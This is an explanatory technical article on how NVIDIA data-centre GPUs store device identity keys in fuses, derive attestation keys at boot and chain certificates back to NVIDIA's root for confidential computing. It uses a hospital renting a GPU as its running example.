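# NVIDIA GPU device identity keys and attestation certificates

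## Why a rented GPU needs an identity

A device identity key (DIK) is a private cryptographic key, different in every chip, that NVIDIA has built into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation. GPUs, or graphics processing units, do most of the arithmetic behind modern AI models. Each key comes with a certificate chain, a series of signed statements that begins at NVIDIA and ends at one particular GPU. Someone without physical access to the machine can use the key and its chain to check that a real NVIDIA GPU is doing their work and running firmware NVIDIA has approved. This check is called attestation.

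Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient notes. It owns no suitable GPU, so it rents one in another company's data centre, but it does not trust that company (the operator) with medical records. The hospital cannot know whether the operator is honest, and even if it is, a break-in there would expose the records.

While a model runs on an ordinary server, the prompt, the output and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) all sit as plaintext in the host's memory and on the wiring between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Anyone with enough privilege on the machine can read them. The hospital can encrypt its notes on the way to the data centre and on the disks there, but an ordinary processor can only work on them once they are decrypted. NVIDIA's white paper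 *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents confidential computing as the way to close this gap.

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data and code from whoever operates the machine. The work runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). CPUs had TEEs before GPUs did. Intel's current version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a server with many others. The hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, can normally read all of their memory. It can't read the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) because the CPU encrypts that memory under a temporary key that the host never gets.

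A CVM treats everything beyond the CPU and that encrypted memory as hostile, including the devices plugged into the server. This hardly matters for a disk or a network card, which doesn't need to read the data it stores or forwards, so software in the CVM encrypts the data first. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU is different because it has to compute on the data, so the notes and the weights must at some point be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. If the GPU stayed outside the protected area, the operator could read them there.

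NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected computing environment to the GPU. It blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory, and data crosses the PCIe link (the standard connection between a CPU and its plug-in devices) only in encrypted form. Gu and colleagues tested part of this restriction on an H100, the first Hopper GPU, by reading every address in the window of control registers that a host normally uses to manage the card, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. NVIDIA has not published what these fields do, and the researchers asked it to.

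### The threat model

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware, record or alter traffic on the PCIe link, write new firmware to the GPU board, and move the GPU from one CVM to another. The attacker may also be one of the host's administrators. Nertney and Mandakolathur add attempts to roll software back to an older version, replays of captured messages, and "basic physical attacks", such as using an interposer, a device that sits on a connector and copies what passes through.

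Gu and colleagues put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. The main example is opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside it, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This exclusion matters because the H100's working memory sits inside the package and NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted, so the package is what protects it. The RTX PRO 6000, a newer GPU, has its memory chips outside the package. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), it encrypts the data it exchanges with them.

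Denial of service is also out of scope. The operator can always cut the power, which would stop the hospital from getting its summaries but wouldn't expose its patients' data.

The list of attackers excludes NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, so the hospital has to trust the company that made each chip, along with all the software inside its own CVM. Trusting the CPU side carries risk because researchers have found a series of flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. On the GPU side, most of the relevant firmware is closed, so outsiders have to infer much of what it does.

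### Why an encrypted link is not enough

The GPU and the driver in the CVM need a shared key before they can encrypt anything. They get one through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret over a line that others can listen to. But the exchange works between any two parties. Suppose the operator writes a program that imitates a GPU and connects it to the hospital's CVM in place of the real one. If the driver checks nothing else, the exchange succeeds, the driver encrypts the patient notes with a 256-bit key, and the operator's program decrypts them without having to break any cryptography.

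A genuine GPU in the wrong state would also be a problem. NVIDIA offers programmers a "devtools" mode that keeps all the encryption on but makes the performance counters readable, whereas the full confidential mode disables them. An observer might infer something about the computation from those counters. The two modes could look alike from the CVM's end of the encrypted link, and NVIDIA relies on attestation to tell them apart. A GPU in devtools mode fails attestation.

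The hospital therefore needs evidence that a real NVIDIA GPU holds the key at the other end, and that this GPU is running approved firmware with the right settings.

### Signatures, certificates and revocation

The evidence uses ordinary public-key cryptography, which can be illustrated with a blood test. A laboratory sends a doctor the line "potassium 4.1". Its software first computes a hash of the line, a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing the line to "potassium 6.1" would give a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash. The software then turns the hash into a signature using a private key that the laboratory keeps secret. The laboratory publishes a mathematically related public key, which the doctor can use to check that the signature matches the line, but not to produce a signature.

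The doctor also needs to know that the public key is really the laboratory's, because a forger can make a key pair and put the laboratory's name on it. So the health ministry signs a statement that this public key belongs to this laboratory. This statement is a certificate, and the ministry, which holds a private key for signing certificates, is a certificate authority (CA). If the ministry doesn't want to deal with every laboratory in the country, it can certify a regional office, which then certifies the laboratories in its region. The office is an intermediate CA. The doctor follows the chain from laboratory to office to ministry, and needs only the ministry's public key in advance. No higher authority certifies that key, so the doctor must get it from a reliable source.

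Suppose a thief copies the laboratory's private key. The thief's signatures pass every check described so far, because they are mathematically indistinguishable from the laboratory's own. The regional office has to revoke the certificate, which means declaring it no longer valid, and the doctor has to find out. One standard way is to ask the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Revocation doesn't protect a doctor who never asks. Theft of the ministry's key would be much worse, because the thief could then invent any number of laboratories with valid certificates.

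NVIDIA corresponds to the ministry, and each GPU to a laboratory. The GPU signs a list of measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, instead of a potassium level.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example close to the hospital's case, in which a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. The machine is called the attester, and it produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence and issues a result, and a relying party acts on the result. Here the GPU is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The verifier can be a program inside the hospital's CVM or a service somewhere else.

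A company that licenses its model to the hospital can also be a relying party, because it may not want the operator or the hospital to copy the weights. It can deliver the model encrypted and release the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also describes this use.

Birkholz and colleagues define two further roles that support the verifier. An endorser vouches for the device, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that a correct device should give. NVIDIA claims both roles by name in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products. It also fills both roles for its GPUs and runs its own verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). A hospital that uses NRAS gets the chip, the assurance that the chip is genuine, the list of correct measurements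 and the verdict from one company. The standard allows one entity to hold several roles.

Checking a GPU against NVIDIA's own certificates and reference values limits what the verdict can mean. The check can expose an operator who has swapped the GPU or loaded old firmware, but not a mistake in firmware that NVIDIA approved or a certificate signed for a thief with NVIDIA's own key. Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that attestation serves to confirm that the hardware vendors "did the right thing" therefore seems too strong. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation gives the hospital evidence about the GPU's trustworthiness, but the hospital still has to choose whether to trust NVIDIA.

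The GPU's evidence covers only the GPU, so the hospital also needs matching evidence about the CPU and the CVM. Intel, which offers its own attestation service, warns that checking the GPU alone is not a complete solution.

### Dates, products and cost

NVIDIA first tried a partial version on the Ampere generation, reusing an approach it had developed to stop people copying films. This version could keep data secret but not code, and it protected neither from tampering. The full version came with the H100. The document history in the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur dates early access to 25 July 2023 and the general-access release to 23 February 2024. NVIDIA publicly announced general availability, for one GPU per CVM, on 25 April 2024, according to *Confidential Compute*, an index of its posts. Support for the next generation, Blackwell, followed in August 2025, when NVIDIA declared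 single-GPU mode on the B200 generally available and added the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition.

The table combines the GPUs in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of validated hardware, with the B300, which NVIDIA added, according to its *Release Notes* for the same software.

| GPU | Generation | One GPU per CVM | Several GPUs per CVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Hopper | Yes | Eight, with unencrypted links between the GPUs |
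| B200 | Blackwell | Yes | Up to eight, with encrypted links |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | Yes | Up to eight, with encrypted links |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Blackwell | Yes | No |

A Blackwell GPU does not necessarily support confidential computing. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the DGX Spark, a small computer with a Blackwell GPU, does not. The Vera Rubin NVL72, at the other end of the range, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 and now has it in full production. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack.

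The protection reduces performance somewhat. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and in its tests on a B300 system, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured losses of about 1 to 3% on B200s after careful configuration, but 30 to 40% with some software as shipped. Most of the extra time is spent on communication, because the GPU computes at full speed once the data is inside.

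### The attestation path in outline

NVIDIA fuses a secret into the GPU at the factory. When the GPU boots, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it combines the secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key (AK). The driver in the hospital's CVM then opens an encrypted session with the GPU. In the sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, a verifier in the CVM next collects the GPU's certificate chain, validates it against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks with NVIDIA's OCSP service that no certificate in the chain has been revoked. It requests the attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements, and checks the AK's signature on it. It then downloads two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements, and compares them with the report. One RIM covers the driver, and the other covers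 the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The hospital can instead send the evidence to NRAS and have NVIDIA compare the measurements. Either way, the hospital must also check the CPU's evidence about the CVM. If everything matches, software in the CVM switches the GPU to its ready state, and the hospital sends the first patient note.

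## How the key is fused into the chip and used at boot

Every check the hospital makes depends on a secret number inside the GPU. The number has to survive when the power goes off, and the operator, who owns the card and can rewrite its firmware, must not be able to read or replace it. NVIDIA therefore stores it in fuses on the GPU chip itself. The EEPROM, a memory chip on the GPU board, also keeps its contents without power, but the host can write to it.

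### What NVIDIA writes into the fuses

A fuse is a microscopic link in the silicon that a strong pulse of current changes permanently. Each fuse stores one bit, for example 0 if it is intact and 1 if it has blown. The chip can read its fuses whenever it starts, but a blown fuse can't be restored. On some Hopper GPUs, when a diagnostic test finds a faulty memory channel, it blows a fuse that permanently switches the channel off, and the card keeps working without it. NVIDIA published an advisory about this repair because it also changes the GPU's measurements, which can make some driver versions fail attestation even though the card is still secure.

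NVIDIA sets other fuses at the factory. The slides for *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), list fuses that control whether debugging is possible, which old firmware the chip must refuse, and whether confidential computing is available.

The DIK is also stored in fuses. NVIDIA describes it as the private half of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair, unique to each H100. A key of that length has about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible values, so nobody will find one by guessing. NVIDIA keeps the public half to make the GPU's certificate.

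### Where the secret is generated

A chip can get a key like this in two ways. It can generate the key internally from random noise, store it by blowing its own fuses, and output only the public half, so no copy of the private half ever exists outside the chip. Or a machine in the factory can generate the key and program it into the chip. A copy then exists outside the chip for at least a moment, and everyone who later relies on the GPU has to trust that the copy was deleted. Anyone who kept it could impersonate the GPU without touching it.

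NVIDIA's fullest statement on this is one sentence in the first edition of its white paper. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, wrote that NVIDIA burns the private key into the fuses and keeps the public key, but that "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process". The word "copies" suggests that a factory machine generates the key, because there would be no copies to destroy if the chip made its own key and never released it. However, Nertney may have used the word loosely. The passage doesn't specify which equipment or company handles the keys, or who confirms that the copies are destroyed. The 2025 edition, which added Blackwell, omits the section that contained this sentence.

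Corsec, a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has passed validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a security policy for each product that passes. That policy is another place to look for details about the key, because the maker has to list the product's keys there and explain how it generates and stores them.

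### Secure boot, in order

The fuses would not protect the key if an attacker could load firmware that read it and sent it to the host, which secure boot is meant to prevent. NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware that runs on the GPU, and each boot stage checks the next stage's signature before running it.

NVIDIA developed these protections over several generations. According to Nertney, the V100 authenticated its boot firmware with AES, a cipher that uses the same key to create and check an authentication tag, so the chip had to contain a key that could also approve firmware. Hopper uses public-key signatures, so the chip needs only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. The T4 added firmware encryption to make it harder for attackers to search the code for flaws. NVIDIA also encrypts the firmware of its DGX H100 servers, with a different key for each class of firmware.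 Encryption also makes it harder for independent researchers to find and report flaws.

An NVIDIA engineer gave the boot order on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 … the same thing?* On boards that have an external root-of-trust chip, that chip comes first. A root of trust is the component that starts a chain of checks. Next come the FSP, the GSP and SEC2, which are small processors on the GPU chip that act as controllers and are separate from the cores that do the AI arithmetic.

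The first version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025), a study from IBM and Ohio State, identifies the external chip as Microchip's CEC1736. The chip controls the flash memory on the GPU board, including updates, and authenticates the firmware stored there before the FSP runs it. NVIDIA introduced an external chip for checking firmware with its Ampere generation.

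The **Foundation Security Processor (FSP)** starts from a boot ROM, code built into the silicon that nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware, and on a board with the external chip this is the second check that firmware has to pass. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the internal root of trust on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It starts as soon as the GPU has power and doesn't need the host's CPU. In confidential mode, the GPU's firmware then wipes the GPU's memory and registers and sets up the firewall around the protected memory before opening the PCIe link, so the host can't read data left by the previous customer.

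The **GSP (GPU System Processor)** sets up the GPU and manages its resources. Its firmware comes with the NVIDIA driver, so it is easy to update but starts out in ordinary memory that the host can alter. The firmware has two parts. The first is a short program called the FMC, which Gu and colleagues expand as "First Mutable Code" and the Linux documentation as "Falcon Microcontroller". The second is the resource manager, GSP-RM, which handles most of the GSP's tasks once the GPU is running.

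The driver sends the FSP a message containing the FMC's address in memory, a SHA-384 hash of the FMC, an RSA signature and the public key to check it. The FSP copies the FMC and then verifies the copy, so that the host cannot replace the program after it has been verified. The FMC then copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

According to the Linux documentation, the driver supplies the public key used to check the firmware's signature. If the FSP checked only the signature, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own key and supply the matching public key. The FSP therefore also needs to compare the public key with a value already inside the chip. Chip makers commonly store a hash of their public key for this purpose. The Linux documentation does not describe this step, but secure boot could not work without something like it.

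**SEC2, the Secure Processor,** comes last in the boot order, according to the forum thread. Gu and colleagues describe it as a processor for confidential mode that decrypts incoming data, checks signed commands and erases memory that a program has finished with. The Linux documentation describes the boot as having "no SEC2 involvement", which fits the forum's order if the phrase covers only the steps up to GSP-RM. On Ampere, by contrast, the boot chain began in SEC2's own boot ROM.

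Secure boot accepts whatever carries NVIDIA's signature. Anyone who could sign with NVIDIA's firmware key could therefore get their own code onto the GPU. An operator could also load an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw, unless NVIDIA has revoked it. To expose the second trick, the GPU keeps a record of what it loaded. It hashes each component and adds the hash to a hardware register by a rule of this kind, where ‖ means joining two strings end to end:

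new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Firmware that loads later can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so flawed firmware cannot remove its own measurement. The attestation report includes the final values.

### From the fused secret to the attestation key

The GPU derives its AK from the fused secret and firmware measurements rather than storing it. According to Nertney, it does this "deterministically at each full chip reset", so the same inputs always give the same key, and the DIK then signs a certificate for the AK.

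This closely resembles a method called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. A DICE chip holds a unique device secret, or UDS. When it starts, the boot ROM combines this secret with a hash of the first piece of changeable firmware, C₀:

CDI₀ = F(UDS, H(C₀))

The result is a compound device identifier, or CDI. H is a hash function, and F is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the CDI to the secret. The standard lets the chip maker choose F, and a common choice is HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as a second input. The hardware then blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset. Each layer of firmware repeats the step for the layer after it, and any layer can turn its CDI into a key pair:

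CDIₙ₊₁ = F(CDIₙ, H(Cₙ₊₁))

(private key, public key) = KeyGen(CDIₙ)

A small example shows the effect of changing one byte. Suppose the entire firmware is the word "hello". Its SHA-256 hash begins with the byte 2c (44 in decimal), and we use only that byte as the measurement. Let the fused secret be 37, and let F multiply the two numbers and keep the last two digits. Since 37 × 44 = 1,628, the private key is 28. The public key is the remainder when 2²⁸ is divided by 101, which is 80.

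If the first byte changes so that the firmware reads "Hello", the hash begins with 18, or 24 in decimal. Since 37 × 24 = 888, the private key becomes 88 and the public key 92. A second GPU with the secret 41 and the original firmware would get the private key 4 and the public key 16. The multiplication stands in for a proper one-way function. Someone who knew the private key 28 and the measurement 44 could narrow the secret to four possibilities, which they could not do if the chip used HMAC with a long secret.

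An attacker couldn't boot "Hello" without NVIDIA's signature, so the derivation matters mainly when NVIDIA has signed both versions. Suppose "hello" has a flaw that lets a thief steal the private key 28. NVIDIA releases "Hello" to fix the flaw, and the updated GPU derives the key 88, which the thief can't calculate from 28.

After the update, the thief could still use the stolen key to sign a false report listing the new version's measurements, because the thief still has the certificate that the DIK signed for that key. DICE certificates can record the measurement of the firmware a key is tied to, so a verifier that checks this field can detect the mismatch between the certificate and the report.

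In basic DICE, the long-term identity key also comes from a CDI, so replacing the first piece of firmware changes the device's identity. NVIDIA instead burns this key into the fuses, so it stays the same through every firmware update.

Nertney and Gu et al. each describe the AK derivation in words, without a formula. The NVIDIA engineer on the forum referred the questioner to a recorded talk for the details. The written descriptions don't specify which firmware measurements go into the key, so it is unclear which updates change it. They also don't make clear whether the "fused secret" used to derive the AK is the DIK itself or a separate set of fuses.

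NVIDIA does mention DICE for the BlueField-3, one of its network processors. According to NVIDIA's attestation guide, the company stores one certificate in write-protected memory during production, and the device generates more certificates each time it boots. The GPU also has a lasting identity and derives a key at boot, but this doesn't prove that the two products use the same function.

### How the IBM and Ohio State team worked

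Much of this account comes from people who could not see inside the GPU. They had the source code of NVIDIA's kernel drivers and attestation tools, but not of the firmware or most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues say they inferred the unknown parts from the known ones.

They modified the open drivers to log what passed between the CVM and an H100, and added code to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to record cryptographic operations. NVIDIA's development kit supplied the names of 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP. They recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP over the life of one CVM. They then compared the logs and source code with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts, and reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA.

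The source code and logs are good evidence for anything the driver does, including how it prepares the GSP's firmware, what it sends the FSP, how it obtains the certificates, and how it derives 44 session keys. The evidence for what happens inside the GPU is indirect. Gu and colleagues describe the start of SEC2 as hidden in the hardware and rely on the forum thread for when it occurs in the boot sequence. They also could not have observed the GPU mixing its fused secret with measurements, because neither the secret nor the private key leaves the chip. An outsider could partly test whether this mixing happens by updating the firmware and checking whether the public AK changes.

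### Which processor holds the identity key?

NVIDIA's own material points to three different processors.

In Gu and colleagues' reading of the patents, only SEC2 can access the DIK, and SEC2 generates the attestation report. One of the patents, *Implementing trusted executing environments across multiple processor devices* (Rogers, Overby and colleagues, 2025), comes from an application filed in September 2021. NVIDIA filed two related applications in 2023.

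The 2023 GTC talk suggests that the FSP produces the attestation report, and Gu and colleagues interpret it that way. The drawings of the Hopper GPU in Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides label an FSP, a GSP and a set of "IK fuses" (IK stands for identity key), but no SEC2.

In the certificate chain that Gu and colleagues examined, the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. In the forum thread, the engineer partly supported this link to the GSP by explaining that one partition of its software handles attestation and signs the messages.

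Part of the disagreement may come from changes in the design. The same GTC slides include a drawing of the older Ampere GPU that labels SEC2 and "EK fuses" but no FSP. The 2021 patent application could describe an arrangement that NVIDIA later changed. That explains the 2023 applications less well, although a patent describes what a company wants to protect and needn't match any product it sells.

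The certificate is probably the best evidence of the three because it comes with the actual GPU. But it identifies the component it certifies, which may not be the one wired to the fuses. The GSP's boot ROM might use the DIK to certify the AK, then pass the AK to the attestation partition, which signs reports with it. This is a guess that would fit both the certificate and the forum thread, but it wouldn't explain the patents.

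Gu and colleagues consider the question unimportant for security because all three processors are inside the trusted boundary. That's true for the hospital as long as all three work correctly. The question matters more to someone judging how likely the key is to leak. A boot ROM runs a small amount of fixed code before handing over control, while SEC2 accepts work from ordinary CUDA programs as well as from the drivers, which gives an attacker more opportunities to send it malformed input.

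Gu and colleagues found a second way to start the GSP in NVIDIA's driver code, beginning with Blackwell, that uses SEC2 instead of the FSP. They think NVIDIA may be moving the early security work into SEC2. The Linux documentation, however, describes the FSP route for both Hopper and Blackwell. Both accounts can be right if Blackwell supports two routes or if different Blackwell chips use different ones. The team ran its experiments on an H100, and finding the SEC2 route in the driver doesn't establish which GPUs use it.

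### Could someone extract the secret?

Anyone who extracted the DIK from a single GPU could write a program that impersonates that GPU. The program would generate its own AK, certify it with the stolen DIK, and sign a report containing the expected measurements. The hospital's CVM would then encrypt the patient notes for the program. NVIDIA could stop this by revoking the GPU's certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

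The threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package, partly because doing so would probably destroy the GPU. This reason is stronger for attacks on the patient notes than for attacks on the DIK, because reading the notes from the GPU's memory requires the GPU to keep running. The DIK remains useful after the card is ruined, so an attacker can sacrifice one card to get it, especially an operator with a data centre full of GPUs.

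NVIDIA includes some physical defences. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides list protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for instance through its power supply, to make it skip a check. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection that an attacker might otherwise use to access the chip.

The H100's FIPS validation gives little assurance against this kind of attacker. The card passed at Level 2 of four, which for hardware mainly requires that tampering leave visible evidence. A hospital renting a GPU in another city will never see the card, so it can't check for that evidence.

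The IBM and Ohio State experiments didn't test the fuses either, because the team worked through software and the PCIe link. A mistake in a boot ROM can also let an attacker compromise a chip without opening its package. In 2018, researchers disclosed such a mistake in the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA mobile processor in the Nintendo Switch. NVIDIA could not repair the chips it had already sold, because their boot code was fixed in the silicon, as it is in the FSP.

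## The certificate chain and who issues it

A hospital renting a GPU it has never seen can't know the GPU's public key in advance. NVIDIA links that key to its own root certificate through a chain of certificates. Gu and colleagues extracted the chain from an H100 by intercepting function calls in the driver and in nvTrust, NVIDIA's open-source attestation software.

### The five certificates of an H100

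The table starts at the GPU and ends at NVIDIA's root.

| Certificate | Public key inside | Who signs it | Who supplies it to the verifier | What the signature vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The AK | The GPU, using its DIK | The GPU | The AK belongs to the GPU that holds this DIK |
| Device identity | The DIK | NVIDIA's provisioner CA | The GPU | The DIK belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
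| Provisioner | The provisioner CA's key | NVIDIA's model CA | The driver | This CA may certify individual GPUs |
| Model | The model CA's key | NVIDIA's root CA | The driver | This CA may certify provisioners for one model of GPU |
| Root | The root CA's key | The root CA itself | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | Nothing further, so the hospital has to trust this key from the start |

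Gu and colleagues explain the attestation and device identity certificates in detail but say little about the model and provisioner certificates beyond their names, so the last column is partly inferred for those two. "Model" presumably means a GPU model, not an AI model.

Many GPUs can share the same root, model and provisioner certificates, so NVIDIA can ship these with the driver. The device identity certificate is different for each GPU, and the GPU has to supply it. None of the five certificates needs to be secret, because an impostor who copies one still lacks the matching private key.

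Anyone can make a self-signed root certificate, so the verifier discards the one supplied by the driver and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's. Suppose the operator has built a fake GPU and tampered with the driver. The operator generates a key pair, names it after NVIDIA's root, and uses it to issue a model certificate. The model key then certifies a provisioner, and the provisioner key certifies the fake GPU. Every signature in this chain is valid, but the check fails at the model certificate because NVIDIA's real root key never signed it.

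With an untampered driver, the fake GPU would fail one step sooner, because the driver would supply NVIDIA's real provisioner certificate, and the provisioner's key never signed the fake GPU's identity. A tampered driver is still unsafe even if the root is substituted, because it runs inside the CVM and handles the patient notes. The hospital therefore also needs the CPU's evidence to cover the driver.

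The driver leaves checking the certificate chain to the verifier. It talks to the GPU through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets a host request certificates and measurements from a device and agree on session keys with it. The driver uses an existing SPDM library that would normally validate the chain. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a file in the open-source driver, replaces the library's validation function with one that always returns "true". According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for checking the chain, and the replacement avoids compatibility problems with the library. A hospital that never runs a verifier therefore can't conclude from a working encrypted session that the chain leads to NVIDIA.

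### Inside a certificate

NVIDIA's certificates use X.509, the format that websites also use to identify themselves. The wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), decodes one of them. NVIDIA uses that certificate's key to sign manifests for the ConnectX-7, a network card, and those manifests have their own chain, separate from the GPU's. The example is still useful because a GPU's certificates need most of the same fields.

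| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | NVIDIA CoRIM signer CX7 ID 2 | Names the holder of the key |
| Issuer | NVIDIA CoRIM signing CX7 ICA ID 2 | Names the intermediate CA that signed the certificate |
| Serial number | 20 bytes, beginning 7a:76:ef:eb | Identifies the certificate, for example when the issuer revokes it |
| Validity | 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2039 | Sets the dates between which verifiers should accept it |
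| Public key | 384 bits, on the elliptic curve P-384 | Checks signatures made by the holder |
| Signature algorithm | ECDSA with SHA-384 | Specifies how the issuer signed |
| Issuer's key identifier | Begins 9C:CC:71:CA | Helps a verifier find the right issuer key |
| CA | False | Forbids the holder to issue further certificates |
| Key usage | Digital signature | Limits what the key may do |
| Status addresses | An OCSP server and a list of revoked certificates | Tell a verifier where to ask about revocation |

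The certificate is valid for 15 years. If someone stole the private key in 2027, the certificate would remain valid for another 12 years unless NVIDIA revoked it.

A GPU's device identity certificate probably has "true" in the CA field, because the device identity key (DIK) has to sign the attestation certificate, and under the ordinary X.509 rules only a key whose certificate has that value may sign another certificate. In effect, each GPU is a CA that issues certificates for its own attestation key (AK).

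The example also lacks a firmware hash, which makes sense because it identifies a signer at NVIDIA, not a device. Device certificates can include one. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates for a newer network card. The first three are in the device image, the software NVIDIA supplies for the card. NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during manufacturing, and the card generates the fifth and sixth each time it boots. The fifth includes a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware. The sixth includes a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the matching private key signs the card's measurements.

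A verifier could use such hashes to catch the thief from the earlier "hello" example. Gu and colleagues don't mention a firmware hash in the H100's attestation certificate. If the certificate doesn't contain one, a verifier can't detect the theft by comparing the certificate with the report.

Verifier software also has to know which certificate field holds the hash. X.509 identifies each optional field by a number, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the BlueField-3 stores its hashes under a number that the Trusted Computing Group reserves for another kind of record. The ConnectX-9 uses a different number, so a program written for one card could overlook the hashes on the other.

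Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on an H100, so their list of five certificates may not hold for Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers hardware in the switch trays of the GB200 NVL system, which hold the switches that connect its Blackwell GPUs to each other. Each tray has six separate identities, five for external root-of-trust chips and one for a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs measurements. NVIDIA provides a certificate chain for each identity, and all six sign with 384-bit elliptic-curve keys, the same size as the H100's DIK.

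This makes a 384-bit key likely for Blackwell GPUs too, but it doesn't show how many certificates their chain has. Someone renting a B200 in confidential mode could find out by saving the chain the verifier collects and decoding it with OpenSSL. The most useful points to compare with Hopper's chain would be the root's public key, the number of certificates and whether the attestation certificate contains a firmware hash.

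### NVIDIA Device Identity Services

NVIDIA issues these certificates through NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS). It describes NDIS as a public-key infrastructure for its devices, which means the certificate authorities, their certificates and the services that support them. In its networking documentation, NVIDIA uses the name only for the public website that distributes the certificates.

The front page of that website offers root certificates for the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7, the chain for signing manifests, a set of public keys and a section for reporting problems. It doesn't name GPUs, but GPU certificates depend on NDIS. Gu and colleagues' verifier queries NVIDIA's OCSP service about the certificates in the H100's chain, and NVIDIA's *API Documentation* gives an NDIS address for the service that checks device identity certificates.

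NDIS also has a section for certificate policies, the documents in which a CA normally sets out the rules it follows. The usual template, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2003, has headings for how a CA guards its buildings, how it generates and stores private keys, how many people must act together to use one, who audits the CA and what happens if a key leaks. The hospital can't learn any of this from the certificates themselves, because a signature looks the same whether the signing key was in a guarded vault or on an engineer's laptop. A policy is only NVIDIA's own statement of its rules, so the hospital would also want an auditor to confirm that the company follows them.

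NVIDIA publishes fingerprints for some of its CA certificates. A fingerprint is a hash of the whole certificate, so someone who downloads the certificate can compute the hash and compare it with the published one. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists six fingerprints for the switch trays of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The root's fingerprint begins 69:65:30:95.

The certificates and their fingerprints are on the same page, so an attacker who could alter the page might replace both, and a false root would then pass the comparison. The fingerprint protects better if the user gets it separately, for instance from a contract or a copy saved a year earlier.

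The six certificates also show how NVIDIA extends its hierarchy when it adds a product. The root is NVIDIA Platform Identity CA. The certificate below it, NVIDIA VR NVL Switch Tray Identity, is the intermediate for this type of tray. The other four are issuing CAs numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17.

The gaps in the numbering could mean that NVIDIA has created at least 17 issuing CAs and published four, or that it reserved blocks of numbers for different sites. The names don't indicate where any of the CAs is located. NVIDIA can add another issuing CA without changing the root, and verifiers that already trust the root will accept the trays that the new CA certifies.

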